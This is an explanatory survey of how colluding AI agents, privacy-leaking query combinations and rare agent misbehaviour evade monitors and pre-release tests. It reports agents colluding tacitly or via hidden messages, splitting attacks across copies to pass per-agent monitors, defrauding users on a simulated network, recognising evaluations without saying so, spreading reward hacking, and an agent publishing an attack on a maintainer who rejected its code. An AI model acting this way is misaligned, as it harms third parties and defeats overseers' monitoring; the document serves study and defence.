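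These methods require precisely stated questions, and collusion is hard to state precisely. A rule that no two agents may match 30 times in a row is easy to write down, but copies of the same model would break it without colluding. There is no agreed formula for a rule that no group may benefit improperly at the expense of others. A test for information flow also needs pairs of conversations that differ in only one respect, and natural conversations rarely come in such pairs.

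### Pricing programs that never exchange a message

Agents that collude tacitly send each other no messages about it, so investigators would find none even with access to every log. In the best-known demonstration, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simulated sellers set prices repeatedly. Each seller used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that continually updates its estimate of each price's long-term profit. The sellers could communicate only through their prices, yet they learned to charge more than they could have under competition.

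Calvano and colleagues also examined why the high prices lasted. They forced one program to cut its price and watched how the other responded. The other cut its own price for a while, which made the first cut unprofitable, and then both prices gradually rose again. This response works like a threat, but neither program's log would show it while both kept prices high, because it occurs only after a price cut. The researchers found it by forcing a cut that would not otherwise have occurred.

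Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, reported that pricing agents built on language models reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. A literature review in *Institutional AI* (2026) describes similar results beyond pricing. In experiments from 2024, firms run by language models with persistent memory divided several markets among themselves without communicating. In work by Affonso (2026), shopping platforms and sellers learned to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents independently, without any agreement, and the customers lost out.

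Critics doubt that all such results show collusion. Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of simulated periods to settle, far more than most real markets offer. Abada and Lambin (2023) argued that seemingly collusive prices may come from programs that stop experimenting too early to learn that a lower price would be more profitable.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) went further and studied pricing programs that did not take competitors' prices into account. If the programs' price experiments happened to become correlated, each seller's demand fell little after it raised its price, because its rival had raised prices at the same time. The programs therefore underestimated how sensitive customers were to price. They set high prices without any strategy for doing so and without punishing rivals for price cuts. Like two copies that match without contact, the programs did not coordinate,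 but customers still faced the high prices.

Economists can still observe the effect on prices by comparing markets. They found that German petrol margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, which no single station's records would have been enough to show. But such a comparison can't show whether the programs were punishing one another. To learn that, someone would have to run them under altered conditions, as Calvano and colleagues did with their own simulated programs.

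### Screens for human cartels

Competition authorities have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because human cartels also hide their agreements. One of their tools is a screen, a statistical test for patterns in prices or bids that would be unusual under competition.

The variance screen flags prices that vary unusually little. A cartel has to renegotiate whenever its price changes, so its members tend to hold the price steady even when their costs change. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues (2006) found that when a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation rose by more than 200%. They then searched for clusters of petrol stations with unusually stable prices around Louisville, Kentucky, and found none. Stable costs or long contracts can also keep prices steady, so low variance is at most a reason to investigate further.

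Other screens compare bids. Honest bids for road repairs will rise and fall together because every bidder pays roughly the same for asphalt. Bajari and Ye (2003) therefore proposed removing the effect of known cost factors, such as each firm's distance from the site, and testing whether the remaining variation is independent across firms. If two firms' remaining variation moves together, they may be consulting each other, but honest firms will also look guilty if the investigator has overlooked a common factor. For AI agents, a shared model would be another common factor, and an investigator would have to measure how much agreement it produces before removing its effect.

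Judging by published error rates, bid screens are accurate enough for choosing where to investigate but much too error-prone to support an accusation. Huber and Imhof (2019) combined several screens with machine learning on tenders in the Swiss construction industry, and correctly classified more than 80% of the tenders the model had not seen. Error rates differed between collusive and honest tenders, so an authority has to decide which kind of error it would rather reduce. To train such a model, it also needs data on cartels that have already been exposed, and those may differ from the ones that stay hidden. Because up to one tender in five may be misclassified, authorities go on to look for documents and witnesses, often by offering leniency to the first cartel member who confesses.

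### Committees with a hidden coalition

Unlike competition authorities, researchers who study AI agents can set up the collusion themselves, so they know who took part. Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a collection of such experiments. In its core part, four agents discuss a case and vote on one of two options. In half the runs, two of them have instructions to push the worse option, and they plan this beforehand in a private channel that the monitor cannot read. The 50 scenarios come from 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law.

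The team trained a probe on each agent's activations, then tried several ways to score the group as a whole. One took only the highest probe score. Another subtracted the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which suits a committee with exactly two colluders. A third measured how similar the agents' activations were, without using the probe scores. No method was best in every setting, and Rose and colleagues know of no test that is most powerful for every group size and signal strength.

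On the core scenarios, detection reached an AUROC of 1.00 for all four models tested, meaning it ranked every colluding run above every honest one. Performance was weaker on six new kinds of task, such as sabotaged code review and stock manipulation. The best method on Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of colluding runs in these tasks at a false positive rate of 1%. This figure is rough because the set contains only 72 runs, half of them honest.

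Agents can also hide messages in ordinary text, so even a complete transcript may not show that they communicated. NARCBench tests this with a blackjack game in which one agent secretly tells another when to bet more. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples, caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs, while the best probe method on each model reached an AUROC of at least 0.99. The researchers could measure the collusion without decoding the messages by checking whether the second agent's bets followed the card count.

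*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) gives good reasons to distrust the high scores. In NARCBench, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman built a larger benchmark on the same 50 scenarios and added agents that received the instruction and refused it. The published probe method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Their reconstruction of another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that coordinated privately for an honest purpose.

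They then trained a stronger probe with the refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model was processing. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 86% of attempts when it used only the most suspicious agent's score, compared with 76% when it compared every possible group of agents. This makes sense if the evidence is in each colluder's own instructions. Someone who sees only one agent can therefore detect this kind of collusion if they can examine its internal state, and an operator who can read its prompt doesn't need a probe.

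The public discussion was much less revealing. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman estimated that a monitor given every agent's public position in every round could catch 5% of attempts at a 1% false positive rate. After the vote, a rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990. But by then the committee had already decided, and the rule works only for someone who already knows which option the colluders wanted.

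The activations do seem to retain some trace of the decision itself. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts that let each one choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on those choices. With the instruction removed, the probe distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73. Used as a monitor before the vote, with the instruction in place, it caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false positive rate. When the researchers trained the collusive goal into the models' weights, without mentioning it in any prompt, probes ranked colluding agents above honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. That result is encouraging, though the researchers had planted the goals themselves.

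Collusion is harder to detect when nobody has ordered it. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on an existing experiment in which two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept the agents from sending each other enough of the work to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusive. The five detection methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73. Those that relied on a single score per agent did no better than guessing, while the two that used the agents' full activations together found a weak signal. Only two of the 229 rounds contained any stated reasoning about colluding. Rose and colleagues can't yet say whether the agents were covering for each other or just judging badly.

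### A private channel between cooperative agents

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, measure who gains rather than what agents believe. Their agents share a task with a known best solution, such as allocating software tickets among engineers, moving patients and supplies between hospital departments, or scheduling meetings. The researchers calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have gained by changing only its own action. A pair has an advantage if its average regret is lower than that of the other agents.

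Researchers gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with runs where all the agents talked in public. In one version they gave the pair no instruction to do anything improper, and in the other they told the pair to maximise their joint reward. A language model also read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Models out of 19 | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
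|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 11 | 15 |
| The judge's score rose by at least one point | 2 | 15 |

*Changes relative to runs without a private channel, from Nakamura and colleagues.*

Nakamura and colleagues interpret the left-hand column as evidence that agents collude unprompted and that reading their messages misses most of the collusion. The figures support the second claim better than the first. If the channel made no difference, each pair's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall. At least 11 of the 19 models would then show a rise about a third of the time. At least 15 would show one only about 1% of the time, so the effect of the instruction looks real.

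The one unprompted message they quote also sounds harmless. An agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel, so they may have measured the ordinary benefit of talking to a colleague. That benefit can still disadvantage the agents left out, and the public record would not show where it came from.

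The agents' words and actions also diverged in the other direction. Some pairs planned collusion in their messages and then took ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A monitor that reads only messages would flag those agents, while one that measures only outcomes would not. Both kinds of monitoring would be harder in a real deployment, because the audit assumes that the members of the coalition are already known. An auditor without that knowledge would have to calculate the advantage of every possible pair, and would face the same problem of chance matches as the observer of the 1,000 agents. The auditor would often also lack a known best solution to measure against.

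In the meeting experiments, a growing number of adversaries falsely announced that a particular colleague was away all week, and belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to their number. An agent that treats each announcement as an independent source will be more convinced by five colluders than by one. When each adversary instead spread a false claim about a different colleague, few agents believed these claims in networks where everyone was at most two steps apart, because honest agents could check with their neighbours.

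### Fraud on a simulated social network

Collusion can also make individual misconduct more damaging without making it harder to see. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all of them AI agents. They instructed the fraudsters to get as many users as possible to send them money. The fraudsters could post, comment and send private messages, and the researchers varied whether they could also confer privately with one another.

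When DeepSeek-R1 played the fraudsters, the private channel raised the share of users who lost money from 17% to 41%, and the share of private conversations that ended in a successful fraud from 35% to 60.2%. The fraudsters commented on each other's posts, which gave the posts more exposure, and at least two fraudsters privately contacted 41% of the targets. These fraudsters looked to a target like separate people, each with their own reasons to be trusted.

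Yet a monitor that judged the accounts one at a time worked well. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, read each agent's public posts and comments, gave the agent a risk score and removed it if the score was too high. When the fraudsters also ran on DeepSeek-V3, the monitor caught 74.5% of them and removed no innocent users. The share of users defrauded fell from 15% to 3%. The monitor did not have to identify which agents were working together, because a fraudulent post is suspicious regardless of who supports it.

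This success depends on each fraudster doing something recognisably wrong in public. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Makins and colleagues (2026) that removed this condition by splitting one attack among several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. When the agents belong to different principals, no single party may be able to know that. Even a complete set of official logs may omit the contacts that matter, as it would have in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, where agents coordinated through unauthorised message boards.

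## How harmless requests add up to stalking

When five students' agents each ask Professor Alvarez's agent about a different weekday, each answer reveals little. The answers form a schedule only when they are combined outside her agent, which never sees the instructions that reveal the purpose.

The professor's agent has one advantage over the observers of colluding agents: it receives all five questions. If it keeps one record of its conversations, it can notice that five students asked about five different days. This is weak evidence, because five honest students who each picked a weekday at random would cover the whole week about 4% of the time. With five requests a week, that would happen about once in a thirty-week teaching year, and more often if students who found Monday full moved on to Tuesday.

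### Three limits on five questions

Suppose the agent discloses a person's whereabouts for at most one day per request, two days a week to any one requester, and three days a week in total. If five requesters each ask about a different weekday, the first two limits allow all five requests, but the third stops the agent after three.

| Limit | Five students working together | One person with five identities | Five unrelated students |
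|---|---|---|---|
| One day per request | Whole week disclosed | Whole week disclosed | All answered |
| Two days per requester | Whole week disclosed | Whole week disclosed, unless the agent can link the identities | All answered |
| Three days in total | Three days disclosed | Three days disclosed | Two students refused |

*Effect of each limit taken alone.*

The per-request check would stop a single request for the whole week, and the per-requester limit would stop a student who came back every day with a new question. Neither helps when the questions come from five different requesters. An attacker doesn't need accomplices, since one person can open five accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Signed messages would not expose this, because one person can hold five signing keys. The agent would need a reliable link from each identity to its principal, and even that would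 not expose five real students working together.

The total budget works against both attacks because it applies no matter who is asking. For the same reason, it also blocks honest students, and an attacker who asks three questions early on Monday can use up the budget for everyone else.

It also covers only what the professor's own agent discloses. Her assistants' agents have the time of the staff meeting, and the university may publish her lecture times. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses a related problem in chains of agents. Each agent limits how much its output reveals about its own secrets, but the whole chain can leak significantly more because later agents reuse and transform earlier agents' output.

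### Why a permitted answer can still be a violation

This violates privacy under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information is a violation when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who may expect a physician to receive their medical data, but not a bank's loan officer.

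The theory describes each flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes). When a student's agent learns about the professor's Monday to book a meeting, all five are appropriate. When the students' agents pass their answers to the adversary, the recipient is someone she never dealt with, the information is now her weekly routine, and nobody is using it to book a meeting. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of breach with public data, in which a stranger takes a fact published for a limited purpose and combines it with others for a different purpose.

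So the violation happens in a later exchange that doesn't involve the professor's agent. To apply the theory when it answers, her agent would have to identify the final recipient and the real purpose, but its only evidence for either is what the student says.

### What statisticians learned from databases

Statisticians faced the same problem with databases that answer questions about groups but should not reveal information about individuals. For example, a department's database might report how many of its ten members are free on Thursday evening. Someone who asks about all ten, then about the nine other than Alvarez, can subtract to learn whether Alvarez is free, even though each answer describes a large group. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) calls such a sequence of queries a tracker and notes that trackers are feasible and take little effort to build for any subgroup.

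One defence is query auditing, in which the database's curator checks whether a query might disclose too much before answering it (*Formal approaches to information hiding*, 2011). A common rule is to refuse any query that, combined with earlier answers, isolates too few records. Under this rule, the curator would answer the question about ten people but refuse the one about nine. The curator has to track every past query, which takes heavy computation for a large database, and users can collude to get around limits on what each may ask. Pooling everybody's queries prevents this, but the limit then applies to all users together, so the curator has to refuse honest users too.

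Another defence is to add random noise to the answers. Anyone who can repeat a question often enough can average the noise away, so the curator has to count how much protection each answer uses up. Differential privacy supplies the unit. An answer has a privacy loss of at most ε if changing the protected fact changes the probability of any particular answer by a factor of no more than e^ε. For answers with independent noise, the basic composition formula is

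ε(total) = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

In words, the losses add up. However cleverly somebody combines k answers, they learn no more about the fact than the sum allows.

Suppose an observer thinks a professor is equally likely to be away or not that week, a fact that affects all five weekday answers. One answer with a loss of 0.2 can make the observer at most 55% confident either way. Five such answers have a total loss of 1 and can raise that confidence to at most 73%. These limits are the same whether one student asked all five questions or five students asked one each.

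An agent with a calendar can count privacy loss in the same way, but it mostly can't use noise to reduce it. To keep the loss from a yes-or-no answer about a single half-hour down to 0.2, the agent could tell the truth only 55% of the time. Telling the truth 95% of the time would raise the loss to about 2.9. People can't arrange meetings using answers that are wrong nearly half the time, so the agent has to limit how many answers it gives and how detailed they are.

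### When a refusal is an answer

Suppose the professor's agent answers freely about ordinary hours but declines to discuss private ones. A student who hears "free", "busy" and then "I can't discuss that" knows which hour holds something sensitive. The agent can avoid this only if it bases its refusals on the question and its earlier answers, without looking at the calendar entry. For example, it might refuse every question about evenings, including evenings when the professor has no plans. That protects her hospital appointment but blocks dinner invitations she would have accepted. A refusal under the total budget also reveals to the student that other people have been asking.

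Negotiation can reveal private information in a similar way. If the agent concedes every time slot except Thursday at four for three weeks running, the other side can guess that she has a standing commitment then. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a counterparty can infer such things from patterns of refusal and concession, so checking individual messages is only a partial solution. It adds that agents told to withhold private context still routinely disclose it, for instance by mentioning the commitment behind a decision to justify it.

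### How much agents disclose in ordinary work

Sharma and colleagues measured such disclosures in conversations between two cooperative agents. They used ten synthetic people with an average of 147 personal details each. Each person had 49 tasks, such as negotiating with a landlord, which made 4,410 combinations of sender, recipient and task. GPT-5 labelled which details each task called for. The sender that shared the most necessary details passed on about 46% of them, along with 4.7% of the inappropriate ones. Llama 3.1 8B shared 25% of the necessary details and 0.8% of the inappropriate ones. Leakage rose up to threefold when conversations went from one turn to six.

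None of the seven senders shared much of what the task needed while keeping leakage low, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that sharing and leaking are structurally linked. That seems too strong for a study of open-weight models from two families. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested fifteen agents that operate computers and found only a weak association between completing tasks and leaking, with a correlation of 0.49 that could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios while refusing only 1.7%, so a model can apparently leak little and still attempt the work. It was unusual, though, as twelve of the fifteen agents leaked in more than half of their scenarios, and GPT-5.4 kept its leakage fairly low mainly by refusing.

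Agents can leak private information even when instructed to respect privacy. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems with several users, tested a setup that combined private and shared memory. Under the strictest privacy instructions, it reports a 6.4% rate of inappropriate disclosure in messages between agents. In a system that exchanges many messages a day, even that rate could expose a lot of private information over a few weeks.

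### Would stricter rules solve the problem?

Some stricter rules would make the agent almost no less useful. The professor's agent could stop naming her appointments, which it did in every run of the calendar experiment, because students don't need to know what they are to book a meeting. It could also offer each student two possible times instead of describing a whole day. Together, five students would then learn her availability for at most ten of the eighty half-hours in a forty-hour week. An attacker could keep rejecting offers to learn more, but someone who rejects every offer is easier to notice than someone who asks a single question.

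Beyond that point the rules begin to interfere with coordination. A staff meeting with seven busy assistants may have only one workable slot, and an agent that reveals two times per message could need many rounds to find it. According to Sharma and colleagues' evidence, more leaks also occur in longer conversations. The 2011 paper *Differential Privacy* argues more generally that a system has to reveal some information by design, because otherwise its answers would be useless.

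*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) measured this trade-off. The study divided records among several defending agents so that no single agent could reveal a secret. In one example, separate agents hold customers' names, purchases and insurance claims. Together, the records suggest that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. The 119 scenarios also included harmless combinations that a useful system should allow. The attacking agent received a correct plan in advance, so the results come close to a worst case.

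| How the defending agents decide | Sensitive queries blocked | Success on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step about the request | 31–39% | 64–76% |
| Also estimate what the asker is after | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Share query histories, and refuse if any agent objects | 86–90% | 66–70% |

*Ranges across defending models, from Patil and colleagues. The 31–39% covers Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro only.*

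Suspicion alone blocked most attacks but also interfered with a lot of legitimate work. Sharing histories reduced that interference, which supports judging requests together. However, these defenders were all on the same side, and the researchers had told them which pieces of information were sensitive in combination. Agents of different principals would have to disclose to one another who had been asking about whom. In the calendar case, the professor's agent already holds the whole history, so it could apply this defence by itself if she had told it what to protect.

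### Profiles built from public traces

The rules for the professor's agent don't cover what other people have already published about her. Chen and colleagues built an agent that compiles profiles of real people from public sources, to audit their exposure. They report that more than 90% of the facts it found were accurate, that each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3, and that the agent outperformed human analysts. They also reviewed ten large social media platforms and found cases in which AI search tools still showed personal details, including phone numbers, after users had deleted the original posts.

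Using a pseudonym may not protect people much either. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities. After the links and other direct identifiers were removed, an agent with web search correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and about 90% of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who link their accounts openly are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. The agent also appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists from a set of partly redacted interviews, but nobody could fully confirm those matches because the scientists' real identities were not public.

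Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably detect this use of their models, because each step is a summary, search or ranking that looks benign. A company that checks requests one by one has the same problem as an agent that sees one question about Monday. It could look for patterns across an account's whole history, but a user can spread the work over several accounts or companies.

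### A public attack on a software maintainer

The best-documented case of harassment by an agent dates from February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code change submitted by an agent called MJ Rathbun. The issue was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking his character. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone wanted to know his whereabouts, so this was not stalking in the strict sense, but the agent did collect material about a named person and use it against him.

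Shambaugh learned of the post because the agent replied to the closed request with a link to it, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded at the time. Shambaugh had already recognised it as an AI agent, and its public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub gave him more evidence. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog, describes a 59-hour stretch of activity by day and night, with the attack published eight hours in. That is good evidence of software at work, but it doesn't show whether somebody had ordered the attack.

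The operator came forward anonymously about a week later and, as The Decoder reported, denied commissioning the post or reading it before publication. The operator also said that the agent had switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The only public logs available to test this account are of the GitHub activity. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was posing as an AI. If the agent had compiled the same material without publicizing it, Shambaugh would have had no reason to investigate.

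In other reported cases, a person uses a chatbot but does the harassing themselves. Dupré's *AI Delusions Are Leading to Domestic Abuse, Harassment, and Stalking* describes a woman who knew that her former fiancé was posting accusations about her, which he had developed in long sessions with ChatGPT.

Few cases involving agents have been documented so far. In November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, and linked to Shambaugh's case. Such a collection would depend largely on victims noticing, so it would probably miss people whose movements an agent had pieced together without contacting them.

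## Why tests before deployment and automatic alarms miss rare behaviour

People may never notice that an agent has misled or tracked them, so developers try to find such behaviour before release. Suppose a developer runs a scheduling agent through 10,000 test conversations and finds no false cancellations or leaked timetables. The agent could still misbehave occasionally, but too rarely to have shown up in the tests.

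If the agent misbehaves in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, an agent that passes 10,000 tests without misbehaving could still misbehave in up to 3 of every 10,000 conversations. At that rate, an agent that handles a million conversations a day would misbehave 300 times a day. The real rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the developer can't tell from these tests. To bring the limit down to one case a day, the developer would need three million clean tests.

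### Tests that differ from use

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet. Developers usually choose difficult or adversarial prompts, which helps them find failures but not estimate how common those failures will be. And if misbehaviour depends mainly on the situation, running 100 scenarios 100 times each is closer to 100 tests than to 10,000.

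*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examined how well pre-release tests predict behaviour after release. It looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Tests built from prompts that earlier models had handled badly predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance.

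Models can also often detect that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each type of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

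Newer models seem to be better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on transcripts from evaluations and real use, with questions chosen to suit each model. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

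A model that recognises a test may not mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 brought it up unprompted 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. Anyone who searched only for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

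For the same reason, low rates of stated awareness are only mildly reassuring. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In experiments from 2025, models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated, but a 2026 study of open-weight models found that saying they were being evaluated had little effect on their answers. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave better than usual because it is being tested, or worse because it thinks that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

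### Behaviour that appears only between agents

Testing one agent at a time misses behaviour that develops between agents. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studies a game in which two agents repeatedly review each other's work. They cannot exchange enough of the work to check it, as in the experiment on which Rose and colleagues tested their probes, so the rule requires them to reject it every time. Agents with no shared history do reject it, so testing them would reveal no problem. Collusion, in which both agents accept the work anyway, develops over repeated rounds.

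*PROVE* (2026) explains how this can happen in a similar game without any instruction to cheat. An agent that follows the rule and rejects the other agent's work is told that its verdict was wrong, because the work was correct. This keeps happening, so the agent has more and more reason to abandon the rule.

Group size may also matter. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. The researchers then compared teams of 7 and 256 to find out whether large teams or failing teammates could be the cause. If size is the cause, a test with a handful of agents would miss the cheating.

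The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that agents in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 reasoned that they should continue because their peers had already begun. Testing an agent alone would miss this reasoning because the agent has no peers to follow.

Agents can be tested together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty different agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Running 10,000 conversations for each pair would take 1.9 million tests. Even if a pair never misbehaved in its 10,000 conversations, by the rule of three its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about one in 3,333 conversations, at 95% confidence.

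### Estimating rare behaviour from smaller samples

Developers can make tests more like real use by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 judged these simulated conversations to be tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

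The forecasts were good enough to be useful. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. However, 40 of the 60 were made in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, which the team forecast without looking at the outcome, simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than simply assuming that nothing would change.

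The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might reduce.

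Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is a little under 10%. Their method generates only the next reply, so it would also miss collusion that the new model developed over many exchanges.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test records only whether the behaviour occurred in one attempt, so it can miss a query that produces a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts.

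The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores from the test. Extreme value theory suggests that these scores should lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. By extending the line, a developer can use a test of 1,000 queries, for example, to estimate how dangerous the worst query in 100,000 will be.

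Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to identify a risk that needs attention, but with an error of up to that size, a forecast of 300 cases could mean anything from 30 to 3,000. The method also assumes that later queries will resemble the test queries, which would not be true if an adversary adapted to the model.

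A third approach makes the rare behaviour common and then corrects for having done so. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers altered a model's activations to create an unsafe version, sampled its answers, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model

If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in a million, each occurrence in the unsafe version's samples gets a weight of 1/100,000. Harmless answers get a weight of zero. The average weight over all the samples estimates how often the original model would do harm. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original to fail.

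The estimate applies to one prompt at a time, like the one in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), so somebody still has to choose the prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates rare behaviour across a whole distribution of prompts. Its experiments on 12 models measured excessive use of computing resources, which is easy to recognise.

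Covert misbehaviour is harder to count because all these methods need a way to tell whether an output is bad. That is possible for instructions for making a poison, but not for a message about a cancelled meeting or a question about somebody's Monday. Even a perfect forecast of how often an agent sends such messages would not show how many of them do harm.

### Why most alarms are false

Since testing can't rule out rare misbehaviour, operators also watch agents in use. A monitor has two error rates that matter here. Its recall, r, is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false positive rate, f, is the share of innocent cases it flags. The base rate, b, is the share of all cases that are really bad. The share of alarms that are real is then

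b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose 10 out of a million interactions in a day are bad, and a monitor has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On average, it will flag 9.9 of the bad interactions and about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, the operator would need about 104 people working eight-hour days to review a day's alarms.

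Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in a 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare intrusions are. Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate is what limits such detectors. In the example above, raising recall from 99% to 100% would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. For half of them to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

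Laboratory tests can make an alarm look more reliable than it would be where bad behaviour is rare, because researchers usually include many bad cases. In Rose and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar tasks, half the runs were collusive. With that mix, if a probe caught 38% of collusive runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 97% of its alarms would be real. If only 10 cases in a million were bad, about one alarm in 2,600 from the same probe would be real.

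### What a second check can do

An operator can use a fast monitor to screen everything and a slower one to check what it flags. Suppose the second monitor catches 90% of the bad cases it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. Alternatively, the operator could use the first monitor only where misbehaviour is most likely, such as when an agent deletes an appointment on another agent's word. Suppose there are 1,000 such interactions a day, including 8 of the 10 bad cases.

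| Method | Cases flagged | Bad cases among them | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor on everything | 10,010 | 9.9 | 1 in 1,011 |
| Second monitor added, with independent errors | 109 | 8.9 | 1 in 12 |
| Second monitor added, but repeating 20% of the first one's false alarms | 2,009 | 8.9 | 1 in 225 |
| First monitor on 1,000 risky interactions only | 18 | 7.9 | 4 in 9 |

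*Illustrative calculation for a million interactions a day, 10 of them bad.*

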